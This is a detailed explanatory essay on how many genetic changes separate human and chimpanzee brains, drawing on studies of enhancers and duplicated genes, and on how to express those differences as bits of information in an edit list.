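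A human enhancer might differ from the chimpanzee version by three DNA letters, one that raises its activity by 40 units and two that lower it by 25 and 15. Reversing any one of these changes would alter the enhancer's activity, but together they leave it exactly as active as the chimpanzee version. A count of letters with an effect would therefore include all three, even though a count of enhancers with changed output would exclude this one. Someone turning a chimpanzee genome into one that works like a human's could leave out all three changes.

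The team then measured real combinations in three HARs and found offsetting changes in each. One HAR, 2xHAR.170, has three human variants, so there are eight possible combinations of old and new letters. The new letter at the third position raises activity, and the other two new letters lower it. The effects don't simply add up, because the new letter at the first position strengthens the effect of the one at the third. The third position still varies among living people, so some have one of the most active combinations and others have the least active.

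Whalen and colleagues suggest that a typical HAR enhancer first gained a mutation with a large effect, and that later mutations brought its activity back towards the old level. If so, much of the fast change in HARs offset the effects of earlier mutations. The number of letters that had an effect when they arose could then be much larger than the number needed to explain how human brains differ now. Nobody knows how much larger, because the model can't predict interactions between letters and the team measured all the combinations for only three HARs.

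### The enhancer near Frizzled-8

Researchers tested the enhancer HARE5 in mice, not just in a dish. *Human-Chimpanzee Differences in a FZD8 Enhancer Alter Cell-Cycle Dynamics* (Boyd, Skove and colleagues, 2015) showed that in the mouse cortex, HARE5 touches the start of the gene Frizzled-8 (*FZD8*). The two are about 308,000 letters apart in the human genome, but DNA can fold so that distant parts meet.

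The mice used to measure brain size carried extra copies of *Fzd8* controlled by either the human or the chimpanzee enhancer. Progenitor cells in the embryonic cortex took about 12 hours to divide in ordinary mice and in those with the chimpanzee version, but about 9.2 hours in those with the human version. Just before birth, the area of the cortex's upper surface was 12 percent larger in the mice with the human version. Their cortex was also somewhat thinner, so the whole brain didn't necessarily grow by as much.

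The result is hard to interpret because, as Franchini and Pollard pointed out, the two groups of mice may have carried different numbers of extra copies, inserted at different places in the genome. They wanted an experiment that replaced the mouse's own enhancer with the human one.

Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) did this ten years later in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*. The mice again had a larger cortex and more neurons, but the effect was smaller. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), one referee put the increase reported in the first draft at about 6 percent, and another called it "extremely mild" at 2 to 3 percent.

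The team also edited human and chimpanzee stem cells. Four human-specific letters cause the increase in the enhancer's activity. Human progenitor cells divided less when they were given the chimpanzee letters, and chimpanzee cells divided more when they were given the human ones. The mouse and chimpanzee versions had similar activity, which is strong evidence that the change happened on the human side. All four letters increase the enhancer's activity, whereas the changes in many HARs offset one another. A referee suggested that selection might have favoured each of the four separately.

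This one enhancer therefore adds sixteen to a count of differences between the species, ten to a count of changes on the human side, and four to a count of letters shown to have a joint effect on dividing brain cells.

Its small effect gives a rough idea of how many such enhancers it might take to enlarge a brain. If each one increased the area of the cortex by 6 percent and the effects multiplied, tripling the area would take about 19 enhancers (ln 3 ÷ ln 1.06). At 2.5 percent each, it would take about 44. The effects may not multiply or carry over from mice to apes, but a larger cortex doesn't seem to require thousands of enhancers of this strength.

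### Other experiments in neurons, organoids and mice

In 2025, researchers at UCSF studied HARs in neurons grown from human and chimpanzee cell lines. The human neurons grew several neurites, the projections that nerve cells use to send and receive signals, while the chimpanzee neurons generally grew only one, according to Gadye. When the team put human HARs into chimpanzee neurons, the chimpanzee neurons grew more neurites.

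The researchers also silenced HARs and their chimpanzee counterparts to see which genes responded. *So Fragile, So Human*, a 2026 review, reports that some of the regions controlled genes differently in the two species. To test single letters, the team used prime editing, which can rewrite chosen letters of a cell's own DNA. A summary in Neuroscience News' *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity* links one variant in a HAR to higher activity of the gene *SOCS2* and more neurite growth in human neurons. This is more direct evidence than a reporter assay because it shows that one letter in its natural place affects a neuron's shape, though it doesn't show that the extra growth improves learning.

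In *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*, Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped the human and chimpanzee versions of another region, HAR1984, in cortical organoids, which are small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Chimpanzee organoids with the human version had more progenitors and neurons, and human organoids with the chimpanzee version had fewer. Mice with the human version grew a thicker cortex with folds in some places, although a mouse cortex is normally smooth. Human changes in HARE5 and HAR1984 have now each affected cell numbers in both organoids and mice.

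By contrast, Girskis and colleagues found HARs that appear to slow the division of brain cells, as the Allen Institute's *Sped up evolution may have molded the human brain* reports. Christopher Walsh, who led the study, had expected a larger brain to require faster division. Slower division in some cells and faster division in others could both contribute to a larger brain at different stages of development. You can't predict an enhancer's effect on the brain only from whether it became stronger.

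Evidence about behaviour is much rarer. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) links HAR123 to cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt one's approach when circumstances change. Cognitive flexibility is more closely related to learning than the number of neurons is. But even if an enhancer is necessary for a mental ability, the human changes in it may not have improved that ability.

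Some candidate changes have shown little effect. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* tested two control regions linked to a type of progenitor cell thought to have helped enlarge the cortex. The human versions worked as enhancers in organoids, but not significantly better than the chimpanzee versions. When the researchers silenced one of the regions in the organoids' own DNA, the activity of its presumed target gene fell only slightly, and the drop wasn't statistically significant.

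Larger screens have also found far fewer effects than reporter assays. Song and colleagues describe a screen that deleted 409 HARs, one at a time, from neural stem cells. Only 15 of the deletions, about 4 percent, affected how the cells multiplied. In another screen, researchers silenced 6,358 places where humans have lost a piece of DNA and found that 20 acted as enhancers in a general type of stem cell. This second screen would miss places that are active only in the brain.

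### From a dish to a brain

A reporter assay tests a DNA fragment outside its normal surroundings. In a chromosome, the DNA around an enhancer may be packed too tightly for it to work, or the enhancer may never touch the gene it could control. Whalen and colleagues' assay detected activity in some sequences that are closed off in brain tissue. Even a change that alters a gene's activity may have no further effect. Song and colleagues think that most differences in gene activity between humans and other species are probably neutral, like most differences in DNA.

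The screens that delete or silence regions instead undercount those that matter to the brain. Genes often have several enhancers with overlapping roles, so removing one may have no visible effect even if it matters in combination with others. Most of the screens have also measured only how fast cells multiply or whether a gene becomes less active, so they would miss a HAR that affects how neurons connect in a three-year-old. The 4 percent in the deletion screen is therefore not an upper limit on the share of HARs that matter to the brain. Deleting a whole HAR also doesn't test the effect of the human-specific DNA letters in it.

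So far, very few changes are known to affect anything beyond gene activity. Song and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had definitively linked only a handful of noncoding, human-specific changes to any trait, more than twenty years after the first human genome. Each case has taken a team years of work, so the list is short mainly because the experiments are slow.

All of these experiments also start from a list of candidates. HAR searches consider only DNA that was already conserved, so they miss enhancers that arose from neutral DNA, like many of those studied by Luo and colleagues. That team tested eight of its fast-changing regions in the brains of mouse embryos and found that several were active enhancers. *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development* starts from regions of the same kind that are accessible in human cortical cells, and silences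 them to see which genes change their activity. But all of these searches look for many changes packed close together, so they would miss a single substitution that created or destroyed an important enhancer.

Weiss and colleagues' results suggest that many more changes could lie outside the lists. About 3 percent of the changes they tested altered activity in at least one of three cell types. If the same share of all 14 million human changes did so, the total would be about 400,000, roughly a hundred times the highest estimate for HARs. The changes they tested all arose late in human evolution and may not be typical. Most of those 400,000 would probably make no difference to a living brain, but reporter assays alone can't identify the ones that would.

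## Which changed genes matter, and how many causes are still missing?

Changed genes are easier to test than changed enhancers, because researchers can add a whole gene to an animal or remove it from human tissue. Most of the well-tested examples are duplicated genes. After a duplication, one copy can keep its original function while the other changes. Yoo and colleagues argue that the hundreds of duplicated genes in each ape lineage challenge the usual view that small changes in gene control explain most of the differences between ape species. If they are right, a count based only on enhancers would leave out important causes.

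### Three duplicated genes

*SRGAP2C* is a partial copy of *SRGAP2A*, a gene that all mammals have, and its protein blocks the original one. The original protein limits the number of synapses (connections between neurons) and helps them mature. Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues explain in *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development* (2019) that blocking it makes neurons form more synapses, which take longer to mature. In mice with *SRGAP2C*, neurons in the upper layers of the cortex receive more connections from other cortical neurons, and the mice do better on some tasks that depend on the sensory cortex.

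Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, date *SRGAP2C* to about 2.4 million years ago. They scanned the brains of four macaques with the gene and four without it, ten times each between the ages of 3 and 36 months. The macaques with the gene had smaller brains at 3 months. By the last scan, the ordinary macaques' brains had reached full volume, while those of the other group were still growing. The macaques with the gene were also better at planning and carrying out movements.

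Slow brain development is typical of humans, so the result fits the idea that *SRGAP2C* contributed to it. But each group had only four animals. A virus had inserted the gene at random places in the genome, and a switch from another gene controlled it, so it may not have been active at the same times as in humans. The team found no relationship between the number of inserted copies and the brain measurements, but three of the scanned monkeys had four copies and the other had six, so the sample could hardly have shown one.

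*ARHGAP11B* is older. According to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*, it arose about 5 million years ago, when a mutation duplicated part of the gene *ARHGAP11A*. A later change to a single DNA letter created a new splice site, a place where cells cut the RNA copy of a gene before using it to make a protein. The protein now ends in a sequence only humans have.

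ARHGAP11B increases the number of basal progenitors, a class of dividing cells that helps produce a large cortex. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) found that ferrets with the gene produced cortical neurons for longer and had more neurons in the upper layers. The ferrets also gained many basal radial glia, the type of basal progenitor that researchers think mattered most for enlarging the cortex. Mice with the gene mainly gained a different type.

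The most direct test of the species difference used brain organoids. In *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, adding *ARHGAP11B* to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors, and blocking its protein in human organoids reduced the number to the chimpanzee level. The researchers also removed both *ARHGAP11A* and *ARHGAP11B* from human organoids and put back one at a time. The number of basal radial glia fell only when *ARHGAP11B* was missing.

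One duplication and one changed letter therefore seem to account for the whole difference in basal progenitors, at least in organoids. Yet *NOTCH2NL* and the human versions of HARE5 and HAR1984 also increase the number of progenitor cells. If all these effects are real, they add up to more than the difference between the species. That can happen when several changes are all necessary, or when others have the opposite effect. So nobody can work out how many causes are missing by adding up the shares that known genes explain and subtracting from 100 percent.

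*NOTCH2NL* is a family of partial copies of *NOTCH2*, a gene that helps control when cells stop dividing and specialise. Each copy is about 70,000 letters long. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, a 2024 review, reports that extra *NOTCH2NL* activity increased the number of progenitors in the developing mouse cortex and in human cells. In human organoids that lacked two of the genes, progenitors turned into neurons too early. The review also reports that 72 percent of people missing a segment of chromosome 1 that contains these genes have unusually small heads, and 42 percent of people with an extra copy of the segment have unusually large ones. But the segment contains many other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may be only part of the reason.

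Complete genomes have since changed the account of how the family arose. The review gave other apes a single nonfunctional copy, but *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) reports nine copies in the chimpanzee genome, ten in the bonobo and seven in the gorilla, many of which arose independently of the human ones. So duplication alone can't set humans apart. A more likely candidate is a four-letter deletion near the end of the gene, which occurs only in humans and which the human copies need to make a stable protein. Even that isn't certain, because most of the ape copies produce RNA that could in principle code for a protein, and nobody knows whether it does anything.

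People also vary in how many *NOTCH2NL* genes they have. Of the three that make protein, only *NOTCH2NLA* was present in all 67 human genome copies that Real and colleagues examined. *TBC1D3*, another gene family linked to the growth of the cortex, varies far more. *Independent expansion, selection, and hypervariability of the TBC1D3 gene family in humans* reports that people differ by as many as 20 copies. Most of the activity seems to come from a small subset of the copies, which may be why the rest can vary so much without obvious harm.

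### Changes to one or two amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and changing one DNA letter can replace one amino acid with another. The best-known example is *FOXP2*, whose human protein differs from the chimpanzee one by two amino acids. People with a damaged copy of the gene have severe difficulty speaking. This shows that speech needs a working *FOXP2*, but not that the two human changes affect speech, since a damaged copy could cause the same difficulty even if those changes did nothing.

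Researchers tested the two changes by putting them into the mouse gene, with mixed results, according to Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*. One group reported changes in the calls of newborn mice. Of two later studies of adults, one found very little difference, and the other, which recorded calls under more natural conditions, found differences in their quality. The idea that *FOXP2* drove a recent advance in language has also lost support, because Neanderthals and Denisovans had the same two amino acids and analyses of a more diverse set of human genomes found no sign of recent selection.

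*NOVA1* is a newer candidate, and its human change did come after the split from Neanderthals. Its protein binds to RNA in neurons and affects how the neurons splice it, which can change the proteins they make. At position 197 in the protein, nearly all living people have the amino acid valine, where Neanderthals, Denisovans and most other mammals have isoleucine. Of 650,058 human sequences in a public database, only six had the old version.

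Tajima and colleagues edited mice to carry the human version of NOVA1. The mice grew normally and had brains of normal size, and the protein bound RNA as strongly as before. Hardly any genes became more or less active, but 720 splicing events changed in the midbrain. These changes affected four of the 22 genes linked to vocal behaviour; fewer than one would be expected by chance. The researchers used a loose threshold for each event (p < 0.05), so some of the 720 are probably false positives.

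The calls changed slightly too. When separated from their mothers, altered pups called about as often as unaltered pups but used a different mix of syllables and pitches. Altered adult males made more variable high-frequency calls when courting females. Mothers showed no preference between recordings of the two kinds of pup. Mouse calls are largely innate, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people learn words.

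Two groups had earlier put the old version of *NOVA1* into human organoids. One saw changes in the organoids' shape and electrical activity, but the other, using different stem cells, saw neither. The evidence that selection favoured the human version is also modest. One test gave p = 0.046, which Tajima and colleagues call only suggestive because they had tried several tests, and another gave p = 0.019. *NOVA1* probably affects the brain in some way, but it is too early to connect it to human language.

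### A catalogue of 856 genes

*Genes with human-specific features are primarily involved with brain, immune and metabolic evolution* (Bitar, Kuiper and colleagues, 2019) is an attempt to list every gene that researchers had reported as changed in humans. The team started with a search that returned more than 218,000 publications, picked out 36 relevant ones and added 18 more, mainly by following citations. The 54 papers yielded 982 gene names and other identifiers. After dropping about 130 that they couldn't match to a gene, the team had a list of 856 genes.

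Only 588 of the genes on the list code for proteins. Another 186 are pseudogenes, the broken remains of genes, and 82 make RNA that doesn't code for protein. Gene duplication is the most common type of change, but the list also includes altered sequences, lost genes and changed control regions. A few genes are listed because chimpanzees lost them, so nothing changed in humans.

Duński and Pękowska (2022), in *Keeping the balance*, connect 71 of the 856 genes, about 8 percent, to the development or function of the nervous system, and they consider the list far from complete. A narrower search by Rosas, Szombathy and Szigeti (2026), in *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis*, found 36 with a known connection to dendritic spines, the small bumps on neurons where most excitatory synapses form. Rosas and colleagues screened the genes with an AI chatbot before checking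 the literature by hand, and they acknowledge that the chatbot may have missed some. In most cases the connection comes from studies of the original gene, and researchers have tested the human change itself for only a few.

Bitar and colleagues argue that many of the 588 genes on their list contribute to the human cortex, but their data give only weak support. They took about 1,580 of the most active genes in each of four cell types from the fetal brain and found only 17 to 26 from their list. Chance alone would give about 46, because the list makes up about 3 percent of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. The method may have missed some activity, because it is hard to tell which of several nearly identical gene copies an RNA molecule came from.

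Complete genomes have made it easier to find such copies. *Human-specific gene expansions contribute to brain evolution* (Soto, 2025) reports 213 gene families that expanded in humans. They include 362 gene copies that were present in every modern human genome tested and active in the brain. In an earlier version of the study, 13 families had a human-specific copy that was itself fixed and clearly active in the brain. Soto's team disabled the zebrafish versions of nine genes and added the human copies. Two stood out: *GPR89B*, which made the fish's brains slightly bigger (UC Davis Genome Center, *Finding Human Brain Genes in Duplicated DNA*), and *FRMPD2B*, which altered signals at synapses.

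Duplicated DNA also contains enhancers, and these can change after duplication. *Influence of cis-regulatory elements on expression divergence in human segmental duplications* (2026) describes a reporter assay of 7,760 short sequences from 26 duplicated gene families and their chimpanzee counterparts. When at least one sequence in a human-chimpanzee pair was active, the two differed in activity 35 percent of the time in cells from a nerve-cell cancer and 11 percent of the time in immune cells. Most differences were small, and when two human copies of a sequence differed in the cancer cells, the typical gap was 1.13-fold. The researchers think that a gene's new surroundings after duplication probably affect its activity more than these changes do. If so, a duplication can change a gene's activity without further mutations.

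### What a nearly complete list looks like

All of these catalogues have gaps, but geneticists are much closer to a full list for a later part of human evolution. The ancestors of modern humans separated from those of Neanderthals and Denisovans about 600,000 years ago, and researchers have read the genomes of both groups from fossils. *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins* (Kuhlwilm and Boeckx, 2019) lists 12,027 DNA letters where all living people in large databases have a new version and two Neanderthals and a Denisovan had the old one. Only 42 of these changes, in 36 genes, alter an amino acid.

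That is less than a thousandth of the 14 million fixed changes on the human side, although 600,000 years is a tenth of the time since the split from chimpanzees. The main reason is that chance takes a long time to fix a mutation. A neutral mutation that eventually reaches everyone needs 4*N* generations on average. With an effective population size of 10,000, a common figure for humans, and 25 years per generation:

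4 × 10,000 × 25 = 1,000,000 years

Most neutral mutations that arose after the split from Neanderthals and are now spreading haven't had time to reach everyone. If the list includes every change that more than 90 percent of people carry, it grows to 136,435 changes, including 647 amino-acid changes in 571 genes.

The strict list has also become shorter as more people have had their genomes sequenced. An earlier list had 31,389 letters, many of which were dropped when researchers found people with the old version. *NOVA1* isn't among the 36 genes, presumably because a few people still have isoleucine at position 197. The same problem affected *TKTL1*, which researchers had linked to greater production of neurons in modern humans than in Neanderthals. Tajima and colleagues note that 0.03 to 0.2 percent of living people have the supposedly Neanderthal version. Requiring a change to be present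 in everyone can therefore exclude changes that matter, and a change that meets the requirement may still have no important effect.

Even where geneticists have identified nearly all the changed DNA letters, they know what very few of them do. A large project could introduce each of 42 amino-acid changes into mice, but the changes may work only in combination, and there are about 4.4 trillion possible combinations. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx point out that current methods can't test whole networks of changes at once. There are also thousands of noncoding changes, including 1,952 in known control regions.

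Neanderthals had brains about as large as modern humans' brains, so the changes behind most of the growth in brain size must be older than those on this list. They are among the other 14 million.

### Are there thousands of small causes?

The genes with the best evidence have fairly large effects, partly because large effects are easier to detect. But the variants linked to schooling, test scores and brain volume among living people typically have very small effects. Researchers find these variants with genome-wide association studies, which test millions of genetic variants to see whether the people who carry each one differ, on average, in some trait. The largest such study of years of schooling, which correlates with scores on cognitive tests, covered about 3 million people and found nearly 4,000 variants, each typically associated with a week or two of extra schooling. Studies of test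 scores and brain volume have included fewer people and found fewer variants.

If thousands of places in the genome can slightly alter a brain today, mutations at thousands of places could have altered it over 240,000 generations. Selection for a larger brain could have used many of them, a little at a time. Suppose that 10,000 fixed differences each make the brain 0.1 percent larger or smaller. If chance alone decided the direction of each, the increases and decreases would nearly cancel, and the typical imbalance would be about 100, enough to change brain size by roughly 10 percent. If selection made 5,500 of them increases and 4,500 decreases, the result would be very different:

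1.001^(5,500 − 4,500) ≈ 2.7

Many genetic changes, each too small to have a noticeable effect, could together make the brain almost three times as large, even if nearly half of them reduced its size. Alternatively, 19 to 44 enhancers with effects like those measured for HARE5 would be enough to triple the area of the cortex. We can't infer from the size of the human brain which of these happened.

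Association studies can't settle which changed genes matter, because they detect only the effects of genetic differences that still exist between people. A very beneficial mutation would have spread to everyone long ago, and a very harmful one would have become rare or disappeared, so the common variants that remain mostly have small effects. If everyone has *ARHGAP11B*, such a study wouldn't detect its contribution, however large. Real and colleagues explain that these studies have also usually left out recently duplicated regions, because standard sequencing can't tell the copies apart. Those regions contain some of the strongest candidates.

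Schooling is also an imperfect measure of learning ability, because a variant can be associated with schooling through health, personality or the family a child grows up in. And the genes that make one person slightly better at school than another may not be the ones that let humans, but not chimpanzees, learn language. The studies make it quite likely that the difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees has many small genetic causes, and somewhat likely that the difference in learning ability does too, but a few changes could still account for much of either difference.

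### How many changes in all?

Any total depends on how much evidence is required to count a change. The totals below are numbers of separate mutations, so a duplication of any length counts once.

**Hundreds of changes have a measured effect.** In reporter assays, Whalen and colleagues found altered activity for 159 HARs, and Weiss and colleagues found it for 407 modern-human changes, for a total of more than 500. Including other reporter assays would raise the total to well over a thousand, but the HAR studies agree so poorly with each other that many of those additional results may not hold up. Nearly all of these effects were measured only on a reporter gene in a dish. Only about ten genes or enhancers have evidence from organoids, neurons or living animals, and that evidence is mixed for *FOXP2* and *NOVA1*.

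**About ten thousand more causes are plausible.** HARs contain roughly 13,500 human changes, many of them near genes for brain development. A second estimate gives about 11,000, if constrained sequence contains about 360,000 fixed changes and 3 percent of them alter gene activity, as in Weiss and colleagues' experiment. The two estimates cover different sets of changes, so their agreement is partly luck. Some of the changes in HARs will have no effect on the brain, while some changes elsewhere will affect it. Duplicated genes add only a few hundred events, though each may have a larger effect than a typical substitution.

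**The upper range is a hundred thousand or more.** The number would be that high if only about a third of the changes in constrained sequence affected the brain slightly. Including the 400,000 changes that may alter gene activity somewhere in the body would raise it further, but most of them probably don't affect the brain. No experiment rules out a number this high, because each change could be far too weak to detect on its own. But this range counts every difference that affects the brain, including those that offset one another and those unrelated to learning. Giving an ape a human's ability to learn could require copying far fewer changes.

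## How do you turn DNA differences into bits?

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen allows two bits for each of 125 million differing letters and assigns half of the total to the brain, which gives 125 million bits. Only the number of letters is measured, and it agrees with the 2005 comparison of the two genomes. The brain's half is a guess, and two bits is the amount needed to spell out a letter from scratch, which is a different task from describing a change to a known genome.

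Nielsen's largest error is probably his guess that half of the difference affects the brain, which would amount to more than 60 million letters. Only about 360,000 of the 14 million fixed changes on the human side, or 2.6 percent, lie in stretches of DNA that are conserved across primates, and those stretches serve every organ. Nielsen acknowledges that 125 million bits could be "a tremendous overestimate", and that most of it may be fine-tuning of minor details.

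The two-bit rule counts too many bits for some letters and omits the position of each change. When a substitution replaces a letter, the new letter must be one of the other three, so specifying it takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, instead of 2. Nielsen's total also includes two bits for each deleted letter, though describing a deletion doesn't require listing the letters lost. With positions included, the 35 million mismatched letters take about 330 million bits, and the 5 million insertions and deletions take very roughly another 180 million. Full instructions for turning a chimpanzee genome into a human one would therefore be about twice as long as Nielsen's 250 million bits.

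### The length of a list of edits

Describing a substitution, a change to a single DNA letter, takes about 33 bits, or roughly four bytes. The genome has about 3 billion positions, so specifying the position takes log₂ 3,000,000,000 = 31.5 bits. Specifying which of the three other letters replaces the original takes another 1.58 bits.

Describing 10,000 substitutions takes less than 10,000 times as many bits as describing one. Listing them at 33 bits each would take about 331,000 bits, but that includes the order of the list, which doesn't affect the finished genome. There are 10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 × … × 1 possible orders, and specifying one takes about 118,000 bits. Subtracting this leaves about 212,000 bits, or 27 kilobytes.

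The general name for this quantity is the edit description length: the number of bits needed to state the changes that turn one genome into another, given the first. For *n* substitutions in a genome of *G* letters, there are C(*G*, *n*) ways to choose the positions, and three possible new letters at each. The length is therefore

log₂ C(*G*, *n*) + *n* log₂ 3 ≈ *n* × (log₂(e*G*/*n*) + 1.58)

where e is about 2.718. The approximation works well when *n* is large but still much smaller than *G*. For 10,000 substitutions, e*G*/*n* is about 815,000, and its logarithm is 19.6. Adding 1.58 gives 21.2 bits per substitution, or 212,000 in total. Whoever reads the list also needs to know *n*, but that adds only a couple of dozen bits.

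The table applies the formula to several counts from earlier sections. It also includes a list of 401 changes, the number of human letters whose separate effects researchers isolated in the reporter assay of 32,776 substitutions. The figure of 17.5 million is half of the 35 million mismatches and includes some variation among living people. Scientific American gives a similar figure of at least 15 million changes in the human genome since the common ancestor.

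| What the list contains | Substitutions | Bits per substitution | Total bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human letters with a separate measured effect in one assay | 401 | 25.8 | 10,400 | 1.3 kilobytes |
| Human changes in 250 HARs | 1,125 | 24.4 | 27,000 | 3.4 kilobytes |
| Plausible causes of brain differences | 10,000 | 21.2 | 212,000 | 27 kilobytes |
| Human changes in all HARs | 13,500 | 20.8 | 281,000 | 35 kilobytes |
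| Upper range for the brain | 100,000 | 17.9 | 1.8 million | 220 kilobytes |
| Fixed human changes in constrained primate stretches | 360,000 | 16.1 | 5.8 million | 720 kilobytes |
| All fixed human changes | 14 million | 10.8 | 151 million | 19 megabytes |
| All changes on the human side | 17.5 million | 10.4 | 183 million | 23 megabytes |
| All mismatches, both sides | 35 million | 9.4 | 330 million | 41 megabytes |

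Each substitution takes slightly fewer bits to record as the list grows, because the positions are closer together. Going from 10,000 substitutions to 20,000 raises the total from 212,000 bits to 404,000, so an error in the count causes an almost proportional error in the total.

If 10,000 to 100,000 substitutions affect the brain, the list of them is 70 to 590 times shorter than Nielsen's list of 125 million bits. At Nielsen's rate of five bits per English word, the 212,000 bits needed to list 10,000 substitutions would fill 42,000 words, the length of a short novel, compared with thirty Bibles for Nielsen's list.

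### Copies and rearrangements

Duplicated genes include some of the strongest candidates for a role in the human brain, and a duplication takes few bits to describe. If a computer already has the genome, the description can point to the original letters instead of repeating them. It specifies where the original begins (31.5 bits), how long the copied stretch is (20 bits for any length up to about a million letters), where to insert the copy (31.5 bits) and which way round it goes (1 bit), for a total of 84 bits.

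A copy of *NOTCH2NL* is about 70,000 letters long, so spelling it out would take 140,000 bits. Describing *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that doubled the number of basal progenitors in chimpanzee organoids, as one duplication and one changed letter would take about 117 bits, or less than 15 bytes. Many copies have changed further since they arose, and any changes that matter would have to be listed too. Even so, 300 duplications would add only about 25,000 bits to the 212,000 for 10,000 substitutions.

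Larger rearrangements can take even fewer bits. You can fully describe an inversion by giving its two ends, which takes about 63 bits however many letters lie between them. Franchini and Pollard mention human-specific inversions on chromosomes 1 and 18, and a fusion of two ancestral chromosomes that produced human chromosome 2. Apes have 24 pairs of chromosomes, so there are 276 ways to choose two to join, and four ways to choose which ends meet. That makes 1,104 possible fusions, so picking one takes about 10 bits. This is fewer than a single changed letter takes, even though the fusion changed the layout of the genome more visibly than any substitution did.

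A small insertion or deletion takes more bits to describe than a substitution. If 1,000 of them affect the brain and they average 18 letters, like those in the 2005 comparison, each would need about 48 bits for its position, its length and any letters to add. Together they would take 48,000 bits, nearly a quarter as many as the 10,000 substitutions.

### The 25,000-bit estimate

A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated the difference at about 25,000 bits, in response to Yudkowsky's 2018 essay *Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?* The commenter started from about 2,700 known HARs, of which at least 250 seemed to work as enhancers in the developing brain. They allowed around 30 bits to specify a position in the genome, assumed that the change inside each HAR was small, and multiplied to get the total.

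The comment doesn't show the multiplication behind its total of 25,000 bits. At 30 bits for each of 250 regions, the total would be 7,500. Reaching 25,000 takes 100 bits per region, enough for three substitutions at 33 bits each. The commenter wasn't sure the calculation was right, since many other genes and control regions are involved.

An estimate of 25,000 bits for the changes in 250 HARs is about right. HARs have an average of 4.5 human changes each, which makes 1,125 changes and 27,000 bits. Because the changes are clustered, a list that groups them by region could be shorter. Stating where each region lies takes about 25 bits, and stating the four or five changes within it takes about 40 more, for a total of about 16,000 bits. Spelling out all 250 regions, at an average of 266 letters each, would take 133,000 bits for the letters alone.

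The number of regions is the weak point in the commenter's estimate. According to the Allen Institute, about half of all known HARs are in enhancers that are active in the developing human brain. Counting bits the same way for the changes in half of all HARs gives about 155,000 bits, six times the commenter's figure, and still leaves out every change outside HARs. But many of these enhancers may work just as they do in chimpanzees, since being active in the developing brain doesn't mean that an enhancer's function has changed.

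Another LessWrong user, shohobohaum za, objected to the whole approach. The user doubted that anyone could treat the changes as separate pieces of information, because HARs affect many other parts of the genome and switching one gene on may switch others on or off.

Genes do interact in this way. In *Human-chimpanzee tetraploid system defines mechanisms of species-specific neural gene regulation*, Song, Carter and colleagues (2025) studied cells that contain both a human and a chimpanzee genome. Both genomes are exposed to the same proteins, so if the human copy of a gene is more active than the chimpanzee copy, the cause must be in the DNA close to that gene. They found such local changes affecting *TNIK*, *FOSL2* and *MAZ*, and these changes had widespread effects on other genes involved in producing neurons. In mature neurons, a local change affecting *POU3F2* altered the activity of synapse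 genes and how the neurons fired.

But these further effects don't make the list any longer, because once someone has edited the letters near *POU3F2*, the cell produces them by itself. The bits measure how long the instructions are, however complicated the results. The objection is a stronger argument against the choice of 250 regions. If some changes matter only in combination, experiments that test HARs one at a time will miss them, and the list will be too short.

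### Why the real number could be lower or higher

An edit list reproduces, letter for letter, the changes that happened in human evolution. A brain that learns as well as a human's might not need those particular letters. Suppose a million single-letter changes could each make the brain 0.1 percent larger. Any 1,000 of them together would make it about 2.7 times as large. Listing 1,000 specific changes takes 24,500 bits, but most of those bits would pick out one set from an enormous number that work equally well.

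The genome allows 9 billion single-letter changes, three at each position. If a million of them are suitable, that is one in 9,000, and finding a suitable one takes log₂ 9,000, or 13.1 bits. Finding a thousand takes 13,100 bits, a little over half as many as the exact list requires.

So few bits could be enough for two people who have the same computer program, which prints random lists of 1,000 edits in a fixed order. One person checks the lists until finding one that works, then sends the other only its number. The search would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the number would be about 13,100 bits long. This smaller figure is also closer to the information natural selection had to supply, since selection didn't need to produce one exact set of letters.

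Leaving out changes that cancel each other could also shorten the list. Whalen and colleagues predicted opposing effects on brain enhancers in 14 percent of HARs, and in 38 percent of the smaller set covered by their earlier preprint. If the changes in those regions cancelled exactly, leaving them out would reduce the 281,000 bits for all HARs to between 180,000 and 240,000. The real reduction would be smaller, because most of the opposing changes probably cancel only in part.

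But the list may also be missing most of the changes that matter, because nobody has tested most of the differences outside HARs. If the right count is 100,000 instead of 10,000, the total rises more than eightfold, while the more compact ways of writing the list in the examples above all save less than half. So the uncertainty about the number of bits comes mostly from not knowing how many changes matter.

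### Conditional and absolute descriptions

All of these totals measure the information someone would have to add to a genome they already have. Computer scientists call the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*). The conditional version, *K*(*x*|*y*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y*. If *x* is the human genome and *y* is an ape's, the length of the edit list is an upper bound on *K*(*x*|*y*), because there may be a shorter way to describe the same changes.

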